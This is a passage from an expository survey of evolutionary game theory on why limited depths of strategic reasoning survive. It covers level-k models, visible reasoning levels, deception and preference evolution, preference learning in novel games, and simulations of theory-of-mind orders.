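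It is easier to explain why several reasoning levels coexist than why those levels are low. Suppose a quarter of encounters are Basu's Traveler's Dilemma and the rest are the Hawk-Dove game above, with payoffs in dollars. In the level-k model, a population with only levels 1 and 2 settles at half of each. If level-3 players then appear, they play dove like level 1 but do better in the Traveler's Dilemma, so level 1 dies out. The population settles at 12.5% level 2 and 87.5% level 3. The Hawk-Dove encounters keep two levels in the population, and the Traveler's Dilemma encounters make both levels higher. For most people to stay at level 1 or 2, games that reward undercutting must be rare, have low thresholds, or offer payoffs too small to justify another step of reasoning.

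### Which convention wins when levels are mixed

Mohlin studies which levels survive, whereas Nax and Newton take the levels as given and study which behaviour becomes the convention when people play a game repeatedly. Their level-1 players respond to everyone's current choice, so level 0 represents inertia rather than random choice.

In the main version of their model, the chance of choosing option s is

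P(s) = e^(u(s)/η) / Σ e^(u(r)/η)

Here u(s) is the payoff the player expects from s, the sum is over all options r, and a larger η means more errors.

Alice and Bob each choose a messaging app. App A works with every other app and is worth 3 to its user whatever the other person has. App B is worth 4 if both use it and nothing otherwise. With η at 0.5, a player who expects the other to use B still picks A 12% of the time, because that mistake lowers the expected payoff by only 1. A player who expects A picks B just 0.25% of the time, because that mistake lowers it by 3. This difference favours A whether or not the player's expectation is correct, so it has the same effect at every level. In the long run, Alice and Bob each use A 98% of the time, for any combination of levels from 1 upwards.

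A is the risk-dominant option, the better choice against someone equally likely to pick either. Nax and Newton prove that such an option also prevails in networks of any size. Deeper reasoning does not help people reach the better convention, which here would give each of them a payoff of 4 instead of 3. It can even do slight harm, since two level-2 players have different apps about 4% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for two level-1 players who rarely reconsider at the same moment. Both figures approach zero as errors become rarer, so selection between the levels becomes weak.

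The result depends on players making errors less often when those errors would lose them more payoff. If all errors are about equally likely, both conventions can last in a two-person network.

It also depends on everyone seeing the current state of play. *Cognitive hierarchies in adaptive play* (Khan and Peeters, 2012) studies two populations whose members see only a sample of past choices. When the populations bargain over how to divide something, the one that takes smaller samples gets a worse deal, because the other side's occasional mistakes sway it more easily. Adding some level-2 members to that population gives it equal bargaining power. These members look at their own side's past choices, and because their sample is small, the other side seems just as easy to sway. Levels above 2 add nothing more, and in some other games more sophisticated members leave their whole population worse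 off.

### What depends on level 0

All these results start from an assumption about how level-0 players behave. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020), in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*, describe this behavior as an anchor from outside the model. The usual assumption is that level-0 players choose at random, but they can also follow whatever rule stands out in a particular game.

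In the Traveler's Dilemma, the highest claim stands out. The economist Ariel Rubinstein gave about 2,500 people online a version with claims from 180 to 300, and 55% chose 300. If level 0 makes the highest claim, b, then level 1 undercuts it by one, and reaching the equilibrium at the lowest claim, a, takes b − a steps regardless of the reward. In the experiment with the 80-cent reward, this assumption raises the threshold from level 1 to level 120. The same selection process would therefore either stop almost at once or continue far beyond the levels people show in experiments, depending on what level 0 is assumed to do.

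As in the 11–20 game, the assumption about level-0 play affects how researchers classify real players. In another experiment, 45 game theorists each submitted a single claim for Basu's version, and 23 chose numbers from 95 to 99. These claims are levels 1 to 5 if level 0 claims 100, but if level 0 chooses at random, 96 is level 1, 95 is level 2, and 98 and 99 match no level.

In coordination games, the behavior of level-0 players can determine which option everyone chooses. If level-0 players always go to the worse café, level-1 players go there to meet them, and so does every higher level. Everyone then earns 2 instead of the 3 they would earn by meeting at the better café. Level 0 survives because all levels earn the same.

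Random players can also unsettle a convention. In a 2021 version of their paper, Nax and Newton place a random player at the centre of a network where everyone else interacts only with that player. Level-1 neighbours respond to the central player's latest choice, so the randomness spreads and every pattern of choices keeps recurring. Level-2 neighbours wrongly expect the central player to respond sensibly to them, and they stay with the risk-dominant option. Level 3 behaves like level 1 here and level 4 like level 2, so stability depends on whether the neighbours' level is odd or even.

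## The advantage of being seen to reason less deeply

The results so far mostly assume that players cannot tell how deeply an opponent reasons. In everyday life they often can, because they have met the opponent before or know how that person tends to behave. A deep reasoner who recognises a shallow one can adapt to the other's limits, and the shallow reasoner sometimes gains from this. Economists call this a commitment advantage, because a player who can't change course leaves others to adjust.

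### Programmed players and optimisers

Banerjee and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, studied populations in which some players always use the same strategy and others choose the best response. As Mohlin describes their model, the players who choose the best response know either their opponent's strategy or only how common each strategy is.

In a Hawk-Dove game over food worth 2, optimisers who meet only each other play hawk a third of the time and earn 0.67 on average. If they know only how common each strategy is, they carry on as before when a single newcomer programmed always to play hawk joins them, and the newcomer also earns 0.67. If they recognise the newcomer, they give way, and the newcomer earns 2 at every meeting. As such hawks spread, they meet each other more often and lose 2 each time. Their inability to back down keeps them in the population,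 but they level off at 40%, where hawks and optimisers both earn 0.4, less than the optimisers earned on their own.

Programmed players can survive even if nobody recognises them. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) finds that optimisers who choose the best response to the previous generation's play need not drive out players who inherit a dominated strategy.

### Visible levels in the Traveler's Dilemma

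In the Traveler's Dilemma, both players can gain when one visibly reasons less deeply than the other. Mohlin extended his cognitive game, in which the strategies are reasoning levels, by letting higher-level players recognise lower-level ones. The lower-level player doesn't recognise the higher-level one and plays as usual, and the higher-level player chooses the best response. Two players at the same level recognise this and play the Nash equilibrium.

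His example has claims from 0 to 7 and a reward of 1.5. Level 1 claims 4, and level 2 claims 3 against anyone higher. A player who recognises a lower level undercuts its claim by one, and equals both claim 0. Level 0 dies out, and the other levels earn:

| | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Level 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Level 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

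When everyone is at level 3, everyone earns 0. A level-1 player who joins them earns 1.5 from each meeting, and the level-3 opponent earns 4.5. Level-1 players therefore spread until they meet each other too often.

Mohlin proves that all three levels survive in a single stable mix. He puts the shares of levels 1, 2 and 3 at 13/55, 7/55 and 7/11, but these do not fit his payoffs, since level 3 would earn 1.51 and level 1 only 1.15. Every level earns the same payoff, 1.21, when the shares are 17/89, 9/89 and 63/89, or about 19%, 10% and 71%. By the same logic, in Basu's version with claims from 2 to 100, a population is stable only if it includes every level above 0, as long as the highest level is below 93.

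Visible levels protect shallow players here, but they don't raise the population's payoffs. If levels were hidden in the small example, level-3 players in the level-k model would take over, claim 2 and earn 2 each. They earn less when levels are visible because Mohlin assumes that players of the same level who recognise each other play the equilibrium, which is the worst outcome for both. He reports similar results under two other assumptions about such players.

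Mohlin also concludes that in games like Hawk-Dove, all visible levels above 0 become equally common if there are enough of them. His proof simplifies the payoffs by subtracting a fixed amount whenever the opponent plays dove. This is harmless if a player's type doesn't affect what the opponent does, but visible types do affect it, so the subtraction removes the benefit of making an opponent play dove. With the original payoffs and levels 0 to 2, level 1 dies out, and the population settles at 77% level 0 and 23% level 2. Level-0 players, who choose at random, do well because level-2 players recognise them and play dove.

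### Looking one step ahead or three

*Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) studies foresight in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns A if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns A + 1, and the cooperator earns nothing. The number of rounds is random and usually large.

Depth here is the number of rounds remaining when a player learns when the game will end. A player with foresight L1 learns this in the last round, a player with L2 when two rounds remain, and so on. A player's type includes both foresight and a way of playing. At the start, each player sees the other's foresight with probability p, independently of what the other sees.

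As in the Traveler's Dilemma, it pays to be one step ahead. If an opponent will defect from a certain round onwards, the best response is to start one round earlier. One might expect this to push foresight up without limit, but Heller finds a stable population that contains only L1 and L3. Its members play as follows:

- Until they know when the game will end, they cooperate unless the two players made different choices in the previous round. Game theorists call this rule "pavlov".
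- L1 players defect in the last round.
- L3 players defect in the last two rounds. When three rounds remain, they also defect if they have recognised the opponent as another L3 player, but not if the opponent is an L1 player or a stranger.

Everyone defects in the last round, so only the two rounds before it distinguish the types. With A at 5 and p at 0.5, players earn the following in those two rounds, before any cost of foresight:

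| | Against L1 | Against L2 | Against L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| L2 | 11 | 6 | 3.5 |
| L3 | 11 | 6.5 | 4 |

An L3 player gains a point from an L1 opponent by defecting when two rounds remain. But L3 players do worse against each other, because those who recognise their opponent defect a round earlier. Each type therefore does better when it is rare. If c is the cost of L3, the two types earn the same when the share of L3 players is

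(1 − c) / (p(A − 1))

In the example, with no cost, each type makes up half the population and earns 7.5. An L2 player would earn only 7.25, because L3 players who recognise L2 also defect early, and L2 players learn of the ending too late to defect early themselves.

L3 players treat strangers as they treat L1 players, so an L1 player gains nothing extra from being recognised. The advantage of L1 players is that, unlike L3 players, they don't lose when others recognise them.

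### Why other combinations fail

Heller shows that this is the only stable mix among populations whose members cooperate early in the game as long as nobody has defected. The proof assumes that A is above 3 and that extra foresight carries only a small penalty. Repeated games rarely have an ESS in the strict sense, because strategies get the same payoff if they differ only in situations that never arise. Heller therefore gives every choice a small chance of error and identifies which ESS remain as errors become rarer.

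A population with only one level cannot last. If everyone is L1, each player earns 10 over the two rounds in the table, while an L2 newcomer earns 11. The same happens at any other single level, because a player who looks one step further can defect one round earlier.

Two adjacent levels fail because the lower one gains nothing from its limits. L2 players earn one point more than L1 players against both types. L2 players defect against everyone when two rounds remain, and one round earlier they don't yet know that the end is near, so recognising an L1 opponent gives them no reason to behave differently.

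A gap of more than two steps fails for another reason. Suppose a population contains L1 players and players at L4 or above. If the deeper players defect as late as L3 players would, L3 players do just as well in the game and have a smaller payoff penalty for their foresight. If the deeper players instead defect earlier against strangers, Heller shows that some L2 players must also be present. L1 and L2 players then earn the same only at one particular share of deeper players. At that share, their earnings are equal whatever the ratio of L1 to L2, so nothing restores that ratio after a disturbance.

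The lower level also has to be L1. In a mix of L2 and L4, for example, L1 newcomers would gain extra rounds of cooperation from opponents who recognise them.

None of this requires foresight to be costly. L1 players still make up half the population in the example when all costs are zero. Cost does matter for the levels above L3. Players at L4 and above behave just like L3 players in this population, so they can replace L3 players by drift if foresight is free. Selection then does not limit how far the deeper players look ahead. Even a small extra cost for L4 prevents this drift.

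### Too little or too much visibility

Without costs, Heller's mix is stable when p lies between A/(A − 1)² and (A − 1)/A. When A is 5, this range is about 0.31 to 0.8, and it widens as A increases.

When p is too low, L3 players rarely recognise each other and so become very common. Once L1 players make up less than 20% of the population in the example, an L3 player facing a stranger should no longer wait until two rounds remain to defect, because the opponent is probably another L3 player, against whom defecting a round earlier gains a point.

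When p is too high, players keep gaining by looking further ahead than their opponents. Suppose an L4 player has recognised an L3 opponent and knows that four rounds remain. Defecting at once earns 8 over the next three rounds. Waiting one round earns 9.5 if p is 0.5, but only 7.5 if p is 0.9, because the opponent has then probably recognised the L4 player and will defect in the next round. Once players do better by defecting a round earlier, they also do better by looking further ahead, and the same calculation applies to the next level. No population that cooperates early on is stable in this range. If there is a highest possible level and having it lowers a player's payoff little enough, Heller finds that any stable population that cooperates early on would have to include players at that level when p is high, and would consist only of them when p is low.

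Heller also finds many stable populations that do not always cooperate early in the game. In one, everyone has L1 and always defects. For any level, there is a stable population in which everyone has that level, as long as p is above zero and games are long enough. Its members repeat a fixed cycle of cooperation and defection, and when they see an opponent with a different level, they switch to a cycle that gives that opponent a lower payoff. Seeing opponents' levels can therefore keep a foresight of either 50 rounds or one round stable, depending on how players use what they see.

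Heller gives two reasons to pay less attention to stable populations without early cooperation. First, a small group of newcomers can upset the ones examined. If games last about 100 rounds on average and A is 5, players who follow pavlov can overtake a population that always defects once they make up 0.25% of it. Heller conjectures, but does not prove, that all stable populations without early cooperation have this weakness. Second, when Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play ten-round games, most pairs cooperated for the first six rounds and began to defect only in the last four.

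### Pretending to be shallow

The economist Larry Samuelson objected to models that simply assume visibility because, as Mohlin reports, assuming it without good reason lets a modeller explain the survival of almost any departure from rational self-interest. Mohlin replies that his own assumption is natural, because a deeper theory of mind consists of being good at working out how others think.

This has some experimental support. Bayer and Renou (2010) found that people with greater cognitive ability made better use of information about their opponents' ability. But using such information is easier than obtaining it. Mohlin's reply also doesn't explain why players at the same level should recognise each other, and both his result and Heller's depend on what happens when they do.

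L3 players have a strong motive to pass for L1 players. Heller considers what happens if everyone can display any level without lowering their payoff. If players cooperated at all, there would be a last round in which they did. A player with long foresight could display the same level as everyone else, play as they do before that round, and defect from that round onwards. This would earn more than following the others, so in equilibrium everyone defects in every round.

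In a less extreme version, lying and detecting lies both take effort. The chance of seeing an opponent's true level rises with one's own effort and falls with the opponent's. Heller sketches a proof that L1 and L3 can again coexist. L1 players make no effort, while L3 players work to look like L1 players and to see through others who do the same. This version explains how much effort players put into hiding their level and detecting others'. But the result still holds only if the chance that one L3 player detects another stays within the range that protects the original mix, which it would not if deception were much easier than detection.

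### Deception and efficient populations

In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, Heller and Mohlin later let the ability to deceive evolve along with players' preferences. Each type consists of a level and a set of inherited preferences, which may differ from the payoffs that determine the type's growth. The level ranks the ability to deceive and does not count steps of reasoning. Higher levels carry larger payoff deductions.

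When a higher-level player meets a lower-level one, there is some chance that the higher-level player deceives the other. The deceiver sees the opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The opponent then chooses the best response to that false belief. If there is no deception, both players see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium based on them.

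This gives deeper players a great deal of power, yet in almost all games they are absent from every stable population. Everyone is at the lowest level, and everyone makes the choice that gives the two players the highest total payoff. Heller and Mohlin call such play efficient. Their proof has three main steps:

- Suppose players of some type play inefficiently with each other. Newcomers at the same level could treat everyone else as that type does but play efficiently among themselves, and they would spread. Game theorists call this a secret handshake.
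- Suppose each type plays efficiently with its own kind but not with another type. Whichever type became slightly more common would then meet its own kind more often and pull further ahead, so the mix would not be stable.
- Once everyone makes the same efficient choice, a higher level has a cost and no benefit.

Efficiency is necessary for stability but not sufficient, because deceivers might still invade. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma with Heller's payoffs, cooperators can inherit preferences that lead them to defect against anyone they see is willing to defect. A deceiver avoids this punishment and gains 1 by defecting. Let kₙ be the cost of level n, and qₙ its chance of deceiving a player at the lowest level. Cooperation is stable exactly when

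1 ≤ kₙ / qₙ for every level n above the lowest

Say that reasoning at level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 0.3. If level-2 players deceive their opponents a quarter of the time, the ratio of this loss to the probability of deception is 1.2, and they cannot invade. If they deceive half the time, the ratio is 0.6, so they can invade and the game has no stable population. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations would cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and a mix of levels that play inefficiently.

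Rock-paper-scissors is an exception, because every outcome has the same total payoff. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and level 2 players always deceive level 1 players but have 1 deducted from their payoff. If the deductions for higher levels are too large for those levels to be worthwhile, any mix of levels 1 and 2 is stable. When nearly everyone is at level 2, everyone gets almost −1, though they would all average 0 if nobody acquired the ability to deceive.

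This model partly answers Samuelson's objection, since players can evolve the ability to hide their preferences and detect those of others. It still assumes that equally sophisticated players see each other's preferences. In an extension, players who are not being deceived see their opponent's preferences only with some probability between 0 and 1. The prisoner's dilemma then has no stable population, no matter how much fitness players give up to deceive.

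*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises a related criticism, that models in which preferences evolve leave out players who simply commit to an action, like Banerjee and Weibull's programmed players. It finds that the models' predictions can still hold with such players included if more complex strategies carry a cost.

A 2015 draft of *Coevolution of deception and preferences* also considers equals who cannot see each other's preferences. Newcomers then cannot recognise their own kind, so the secret handshake fails. Any outcome, even an inefficient one, is stable if each player would do strictly worse by leaving it. In the game with two cafés, a population that meets at the worse café can therefore last, whereas only meeting at the better one is stable when equals can see each other's preferences.

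## How unfamiliar games favour players who learn others' preferences

In Heller and Mohlin's model of deception, players either see each other's preferences or fail to. In ordinary life, people mostly have to infer others' preferences from their behaviour. In Robalino and Robson's model, players who can do this take over the population, provided that new situations arrive neither too fast nor too slowly. This result contradicts Stahl's conclusion that being right is just as good as being smart.

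### Two restaurants and four dishes

In the simplest version of the model, two players move in turn and each has two options. Suppose Ann picks one of two restaurants, and Bob then orders one of the two dishes served there for them to share. The order of moves is the same in every game, but the four dishes on the menus are drawn at random each time from a list of existing dishes. Ann knows how much she would enjoy each dish but not how much Bob would. There are many Anns and many Bobs, who meet at random. All the Bobs have the same tastes, and everyone can see what earlier pairs chose.

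Tonight the first restaurant serves curry, worth 10 to Ann, and lentils, worth 1. The second serves pizza, worth 8, and pasta, worth 4. Ann should go to the first restaurant if Bob would order curry there, and to the second if he would order lentils.

A naive Ann treats each set of menus as a separate problem. When a set is new to her, she applies a fixed rule to her own payoffs, such as choosing the restaurant with the higher average, which here is the second. A preference learner instead recalls an evening when some Bob chose between curry and lentils, regardless of what the other restaurant was serving. This comparison has only two levels of depth, since players either attribute preferences to others or do not.

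The model's assumptions favour naive players. Naive players can play perfectly the second time they meet a game, and both types always choose an option that is best whatever Bob does, if there is one. Preference learners may otherwise play arbitrarily badly until they know Bob's relevant preferences.

Even so, a naive player cannot avoid mistakes in new games. Suppose Ann's tastes and Bob's are unrelated. Three cases are equally likely:

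- Ann's favourite dish shares a restaurant with her second favourite. Her choice is then obvious.
- It shares a restaurant with her least favourite, as it does tonight. Any rule based on her own payoffs is then wrong half the time.
- It shares a restaurant with her third favourite. Going there is wrong a quarter of the time, and going to the other restaurant is wrong more often.

The best naive rule is therefore wrong in a quarter of all new games.

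### Counting comparisons and counting games

The list of dishes starts with N entries and gains one at the beginning of each period, so period n has N + n dishes. Players then play (N + n)^α games before the next dish arrives. The lower α is, the sooner new dishes arrive.

Each new dish adds N + n − 1 comparisons between two dishes, and preference learners have to see Bob make each of them. If α is above 1, the number of games in a period grows faster than the number of new comparisons, and Robalino and Robson prove that the learners then learn almost all of Bob's preferences. If α is below 1, there are too few games for them to do so.

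Naive players have far more to learn. Any of the N + n dishes can fill each of the four places, so there are (N + n)⁴ possible games. By the end of period n, players have played at most (N + n)^(α+1) games in total. The share of possible games that a naive player can have met is therefore at most

(N + n)^(α+1) / (N + n)⁴ = (N + n)^(α−3)

This approaches zero whenever α is below 3. The following figures are for α = 2 and a list that starts with one dish:

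| Dishes | Comparisons to learn | Possible games | Games played so far | Largest share of games already met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10,000 | 384 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 million | 338,000 | 0.34% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1 trillion | 334 million | 0.03% |

When α is between 1 and 3, preference learners eventually know what Bob will do in nearly every game, while nearly every game is still new to naive players. How well naive players do in familiar games hardly matters, because they almost never play one.

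### The general theorem

The full model allows any number of stages and any number of options, A, at each decision. The winning type is a preference learner who works backwards from the last move, choosing the best option given what later players will do, which results in a subgame perfect equilibrium. If α lies between 1 and A² − 1, this type's share approaches 100% in every role except the last, where players have no later moves to predict.

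Preference learners learn about the other players in the same backward order. They learn the last player's preferences directly from that player's choices. Once they know these, they can tell which final outcomes the second-to-last player was choosing between, and so can infer that player's preferences too. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier player.

The upper limit comes from the second-to-last player, whose decision can lead to A² endings. Players who move earlier face more possible games. With two options and three stages, naive players fall behind when α is below 7 in the first role and below 3 in the second. The learners' threshold is 1 in every role because they learn one comparison at a time.

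Outside this range, sophistication has no guaranteed advantage:

- Below 1, new outcomes overwhelm everyone, and success depends on how each type plays when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Naive players can at best match the learners if their default rule is no better.
- Above A² − 1, naive players in the second-to-last role have already met most of the games they face. If they play perfectly the second time, they may do as well as the learners.

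In either case, naive players could gain the advantage if learning preferences reduced a player's payoff. Within the range, the theorem still holds if preference learners lose a small enough amount in every game. For the restaurant game, suppose that payoffs are independent and evenly spread between 1 and 2. Choosing by averages then earns 1.617 per game and knowing Bob's preferences earns 1.667, so the loss has to stay below 0.05, or 3% of the learners' payoff. Robalino and Robson point out that memory demands might favour the learners, who remember comparisons instead of whole games.

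They also suggest that faster change could have started the growth of sophistication, and connect this with human ancestors' move from the trees to the savannah. The theorem is consistent with this but provides no evidence about when or how fast their environment changed.

### Why a lucky simple player no longer keeps up

Stahl argued that simple players could have a fixed response to every game, and that one such type would always be right. Robalino and Robson allow only a finite number of naive rules, while new games keep arriving. Any particular rule is almost certain to fail in some lasting share of these new games. One could describe a rule in hindsight that would have been right every time, but choosing it in advance would require knowing which games were coming.

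Sorting games into a few classes, as Stahl also suggests, doesn't solve the problem for simple players either. Two evenings can be in the same class based on Ann's payoffs but call for different choices because Bob likes some of the dishes involved more than others.

The advantage of learning others' preferences depends on limiting the range of naive types. In an early version of the argument, *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson, 2014) accepts that a full range would include an unbeatable type, which would defeat preference learners if learning reduced their fitness, but considers such a range implausible when games are new.

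Two other assumptions matter. All the Bobs share the same tastes, so Ann can learn about tonight's partner from other Bobs' choices instead of having to learn about each partner separately. The populations are also large, so no single Bob can influence what the Anns believe. A Bob who always dined with the same Ann might order a dish he disliked to mislead her about what he would choose on later evenings.

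Robalino and Robson also describe a version in which each new outcome replaces an old one, so the list of outcomes does not keep growing. Preference learners can again keep up with a rate of change that is too fast for naive players, although they no longer know every relevant preference.

### Do people learn what others want?

Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017), in *Applying "Theory of Mind"*, tested this ability in a laboratory version of the two-stage game. They also compared, in theory, how many examples three kinds of players need to learn the game. With N outcomes, the number grows with N⁴ for naive players and with N² for players who learn others' preferences. It grows only with N for players who also assume that preferences are consistent. If Bob prefers pizza to curry and curry to lentils, these players infer that he prefers pizza to lentils.

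In the experiment, 174 students played 90 rounds with randomly chosen partners, half as first movers and half as second movers. Seven outcomes gave 105 different games. Players saw a question mark in place of their partner's payoff, but they knew it stayed the same from round to round for any given payoff of their own. After round 15, the researchers left out games in which the first mover had an obviously best option. After round 30, they also left out games in which choosing the option with the higher average payoff gave the right answer.

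First movers chose correctly 92% of the time when they had an obviously best option, and 84% of the time when averaging gave the right answer in other games. In the last 60 rounds, they were right 69% of the time when the averages were equal and only 48% of the time when the averages pointed the wrong way. Their choices did improve with experience. Kimbrough and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of information raised the chance of a correct choice:

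- Having met the same game before raised it by 5 percentage points.
- In a new game, having seen enough of their own partners' choices to work out the answer raised it by 9 points.
- Being able to work out the answer only by assuming consistent preferences raised it by 4.5 points, though the evidence for this effect was weak.

People therefore carry some knowledge of others' preferences into new games, but much less reliably than the model's learners do. It is also unclear whose choices they learn from. The 2017 analysis found that what players had seen their own partners do had an effect, but that the choices of everyone else in the session, which players could also see, did not. Kimbrough and colleagues had found the reverse in 2014, using different measures on the same experiment.

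Students also completed a questionnaire about traits associated with autism. Inferring preferences through consistency raised correct choices by 13 points at the low end of the scale and lowered them by an estimated 6 points at the high end. Kimbrough and colleagues take this as a sign that the game measures theory of mind. But students with low scores also benefited more from having seen the same game before, gaining 12 points compared with 1 for those with high scores, and remembering a game does not require attributing preferences to anyone. The questionnaire scores may therefore partly reflect a more general difference in learning.

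### A tournament in which the games vary

Players may also need to predict someone whose payoffs they can see but whose attitude to others they do not know. In a 2020 computer tournament, Qi and Vul, in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, compared three kinds of player:

- Tit-for-tat copied the other player's last move.
- Simple goal-based players assumed that the other player chose at random and picked their own best response.
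- Theory-of-mind players assumed that they faced a simple goal-based player, and used past choices to estimate how much that player cared about others' payoffs.

In the level-k terms used for the 11–20 game, the last two correspond roughly to levels 1 and 2, although Qi and Vul number them 0 and 1. Each came in a selfish, an altruistic and a spiteful version. Every pair played 100 rounds, with new payoffs in each round. The types started with equal shares of the population, and each type's share then changed according to its average earnings.

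When every game was a prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat came to dominate, even though the payoffs varied. When the games could be any two-choice game in which both players had the same position, tit-for-tat died out and the population settled at about 70% selfish simple players and 30% selfish theory-of-mind players. Selfish theory-of-mind players came to dominate only when the two players' positions could also differ.

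Variety alone therefore did not make deeper reasoning win. Theory-of-mind players did well against simple players but misjudged each other, since each treated the other as simple. In games with identical positions, this mistake cancelled out their advantage. The results also come from a single starting mix of player types, and Qi and Vul note that tit-for-tat's performance in the prisoner's dilemmas depends heavily on which other types are present.

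Qi and Vul criticise Robalino and Robson's model because its learners must learn about each new outcome from scratch. The players in Qi and Vul's model estimate a single trait, which they can apply to a new game at once. Their task is easier partly because they see both players' payoffs, whereas Ann has no idea how much Bob likes a dish until she sees him choose.

### Evolved rules for first encounters

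Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé (2019), in *Evolutionary stable solution concepts for initial play*, asked what selection would produce if players never met the same game twice. They gave each of 2,000 simulated players a pair of small computer programs for choosing actions in games with two to ten options per player. Over 100,000 rounds of selection, programs that earned more replaced those that earned less, and programs also changed at random. The set of games kept changing, and players carried nothing over from past games except what selection had built into their programs.

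Across 100 runs, the players ended up choosing a best response to the population 83.8% of the time. A player who always did so would have earned 8% more. In games with a single pure-strategy equilibrium, the evolved players earned an average of 9.09 against each other, while a player who always played that equilibrium would have earned 7.76 against them.

The evolved players usually considered pairs of actions and added up what each player would lose by switching to every other action. They then looked for the pair with the largest product of the two totals, provided both totals were positive. In a Traveler's Dilemma with claims from 4 to 11 and a reward of 2, if both players claim 11, a player who switches to claims of 4 to 10 would lose 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, which adds up to 14. If both claim 4, each of the seven switches loses 2, which also adds up to 14. Half of the evolved players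 chose 4 and half chose 11. With a larger reward they all chose 4, and with a smaller one they all chose 11. In experiments, people's claims depend on the reward in a similar way.

Selection did not make the players' beliefs accurate. In a game where two people want to meet but prefer different places, 59% of players chose their own favourite and expected the other person to give way, and most of them were wrong. In equilibrium, 60% would choose their own favourite, so these mistaken beliefs hardly reduced their payoffs.

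The method was less robust than the main results suggest. When Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé started the programs' memory with random numbers instead of zeros, the method emerged in only 48 of 100 runs. In 46 others, players almost always chose the equilibrium in games with exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium. When the researchers removed options that always earn less than another, the method emerged in 81 runs even with random starting memory. The programs' format also did not allow a chain of best responses to best responses, so the simulation could not show whether deeper reasoning would have done better.

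### Many preferences, little nesting

Robalino and Robson's theorem has a similar limit. In the restaurant game, Ann has to attribute preferences to Bob, who does not need to attribute anything to her. With more stages, the first player has to predict a second player who is predicting a third. The number of such steps cannot exceed the number of later players, so unlimited reasoning brings no advantage in the model.

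Even these steps involve less nesting of beliefs than they seem to. Once a choice has revealed a preference, all preference learners know it, know that the others know it, and so on. According to Kimbrough and colleagues (2014), a longer game therefore gives a player more preferences to learn without requiring more complicated beliefs about beliefs. The model has no type that understands one layer of other people's beliefs but not the next. It shows that selection can favour the first step, from ignoring other people's preferences to learning them, but not how many further steps selection would favour.

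Preference learners who work backwards do not always do better than other preference learners. Their choices become optimal only once later players also work backwards. Until then, according to the 2014 version, another preference learner may earn more by responding to what those players actually do.

Qi and Vul also left out higher levels, partly because people seldom use them and partly because a choice between two options reveals at most one bit of information, which makes a more elaborate model of the other player hard to estimate. They expect higher levels to be more plausible in richer games, where each choice reveals more.

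## How errors and cooperation limit the depth that survives

Robalino and Robson's model leaves open how far selection would push depth. Several simulations include players who reason four or more steps deep, with no payoff deducted for the extra reasoning. In most of them, depth still stops growing. One reason is that players who need to coordinate gain little from reasoning more deeply than their partner. Another is that people make errors when they reason, and each further step builds on the earlier errors.

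### Learning how another player learns

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated players who meet the same opponent many times and learn from every round. Depth here is the order of a player's theory of mind, the number of nested beliefs. An order-0 player attributes no beliefs to the opponent and just estimates how likely each choice is. After each round, the player revises this estimate:

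new μ = old μ + Σ(a − p)

Here p is the probability the player gave to the opponent choosing the first option, and μ is the same estimate on a scale where 0 means 50%. The value of a is 1 if the opponent chose that option and 0 otherwise, and Σ measures how unsure the player still is. A player who starts at 50% with Σ at 0.8 and then sees the opponent choose the first option raises μ to 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 60%. The player then usually picks the option with the higher expected payoff, but sometimes deviates at random.

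An order-1 player assumes that the opponent learns in this way but doesn't know how fast the opponent learns or how often they deviate. For any guess about these two rates, the player can work out what the opponent would now believe and how likely the opponent's past choices would be. The player then uses the guesses that best fit those choices to predict the next one.

An order-2 player must also find out whether the opponent is at order 0 or order 1. In general, an order-k player combines one prediction for each lower order:

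P = λ₀P₀ + λ₁P₁ + … + λₖ₋₁Pₖ₋₁

Pⱼ is what an order-j opponent would probably do. λⱼ is the probability that the opponent is at order j, and it rises when Pⱼ has been accurate. Each player assumes that the opponent reasons less deeply than they do.

Devaine and colleagues paired orders 0 to 4 in all 25 combinations. Each pair played 512 rounds, and the whole simulation ran 500 times. They then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

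The players faced two games. In hide-and-seek, the seeker wins 1 from the hider if both choose the same place and loses 1 otherwise. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places. If they meet, the person who prefers that place gets 2 and the other gets 0.5, and if they miss each other, both lose 1.

### Why competition favours depth and coordination does not

In hide-and-seek, the deeper of any two players wins on average. Order-1 players predict order-0 players very well, while order-0 players almost always mispredict order-1 players. Order 0 therefore dies out first, followed by orders 1, 2 and 3, until everyone is at order 4. Order 4 was the deepest available, so the simulation does not show whether order 5 would have replaced it.

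A deeper player's winnings against a shallower one shrink as the gap in depth widens. An order-1 player facing an order-0 opponent has only one model to fit, the correct one. An order-4 player must work out which of four models is correct, each with its own unknown learning speed and randomness, from the same number of rounds. Devaine and colleagues call this an "informational cost" and present it as part of the reason human depth is limited. In pure hide-and-seek, though, this cost does not stop the deepest players from taking over. Order-4 players break even with each other and beat all shallower players, so order 4 is an ESS against orders 0 to 3.

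In the battle of the sexes, two order-0 players fail to coordinate, and so do two order-1 players. Pairs of different orders do much better, and order-1 players with a deeper partner do best. This is probably because order-1 players expect their partner to adapt to them and so keep choosing their own favourite, and a deeper partner recognises this and gives way. If so, order-1 players have the same commitment advantage that visibly shallow players have in other games, except that the partner must infer their depth from past choices.

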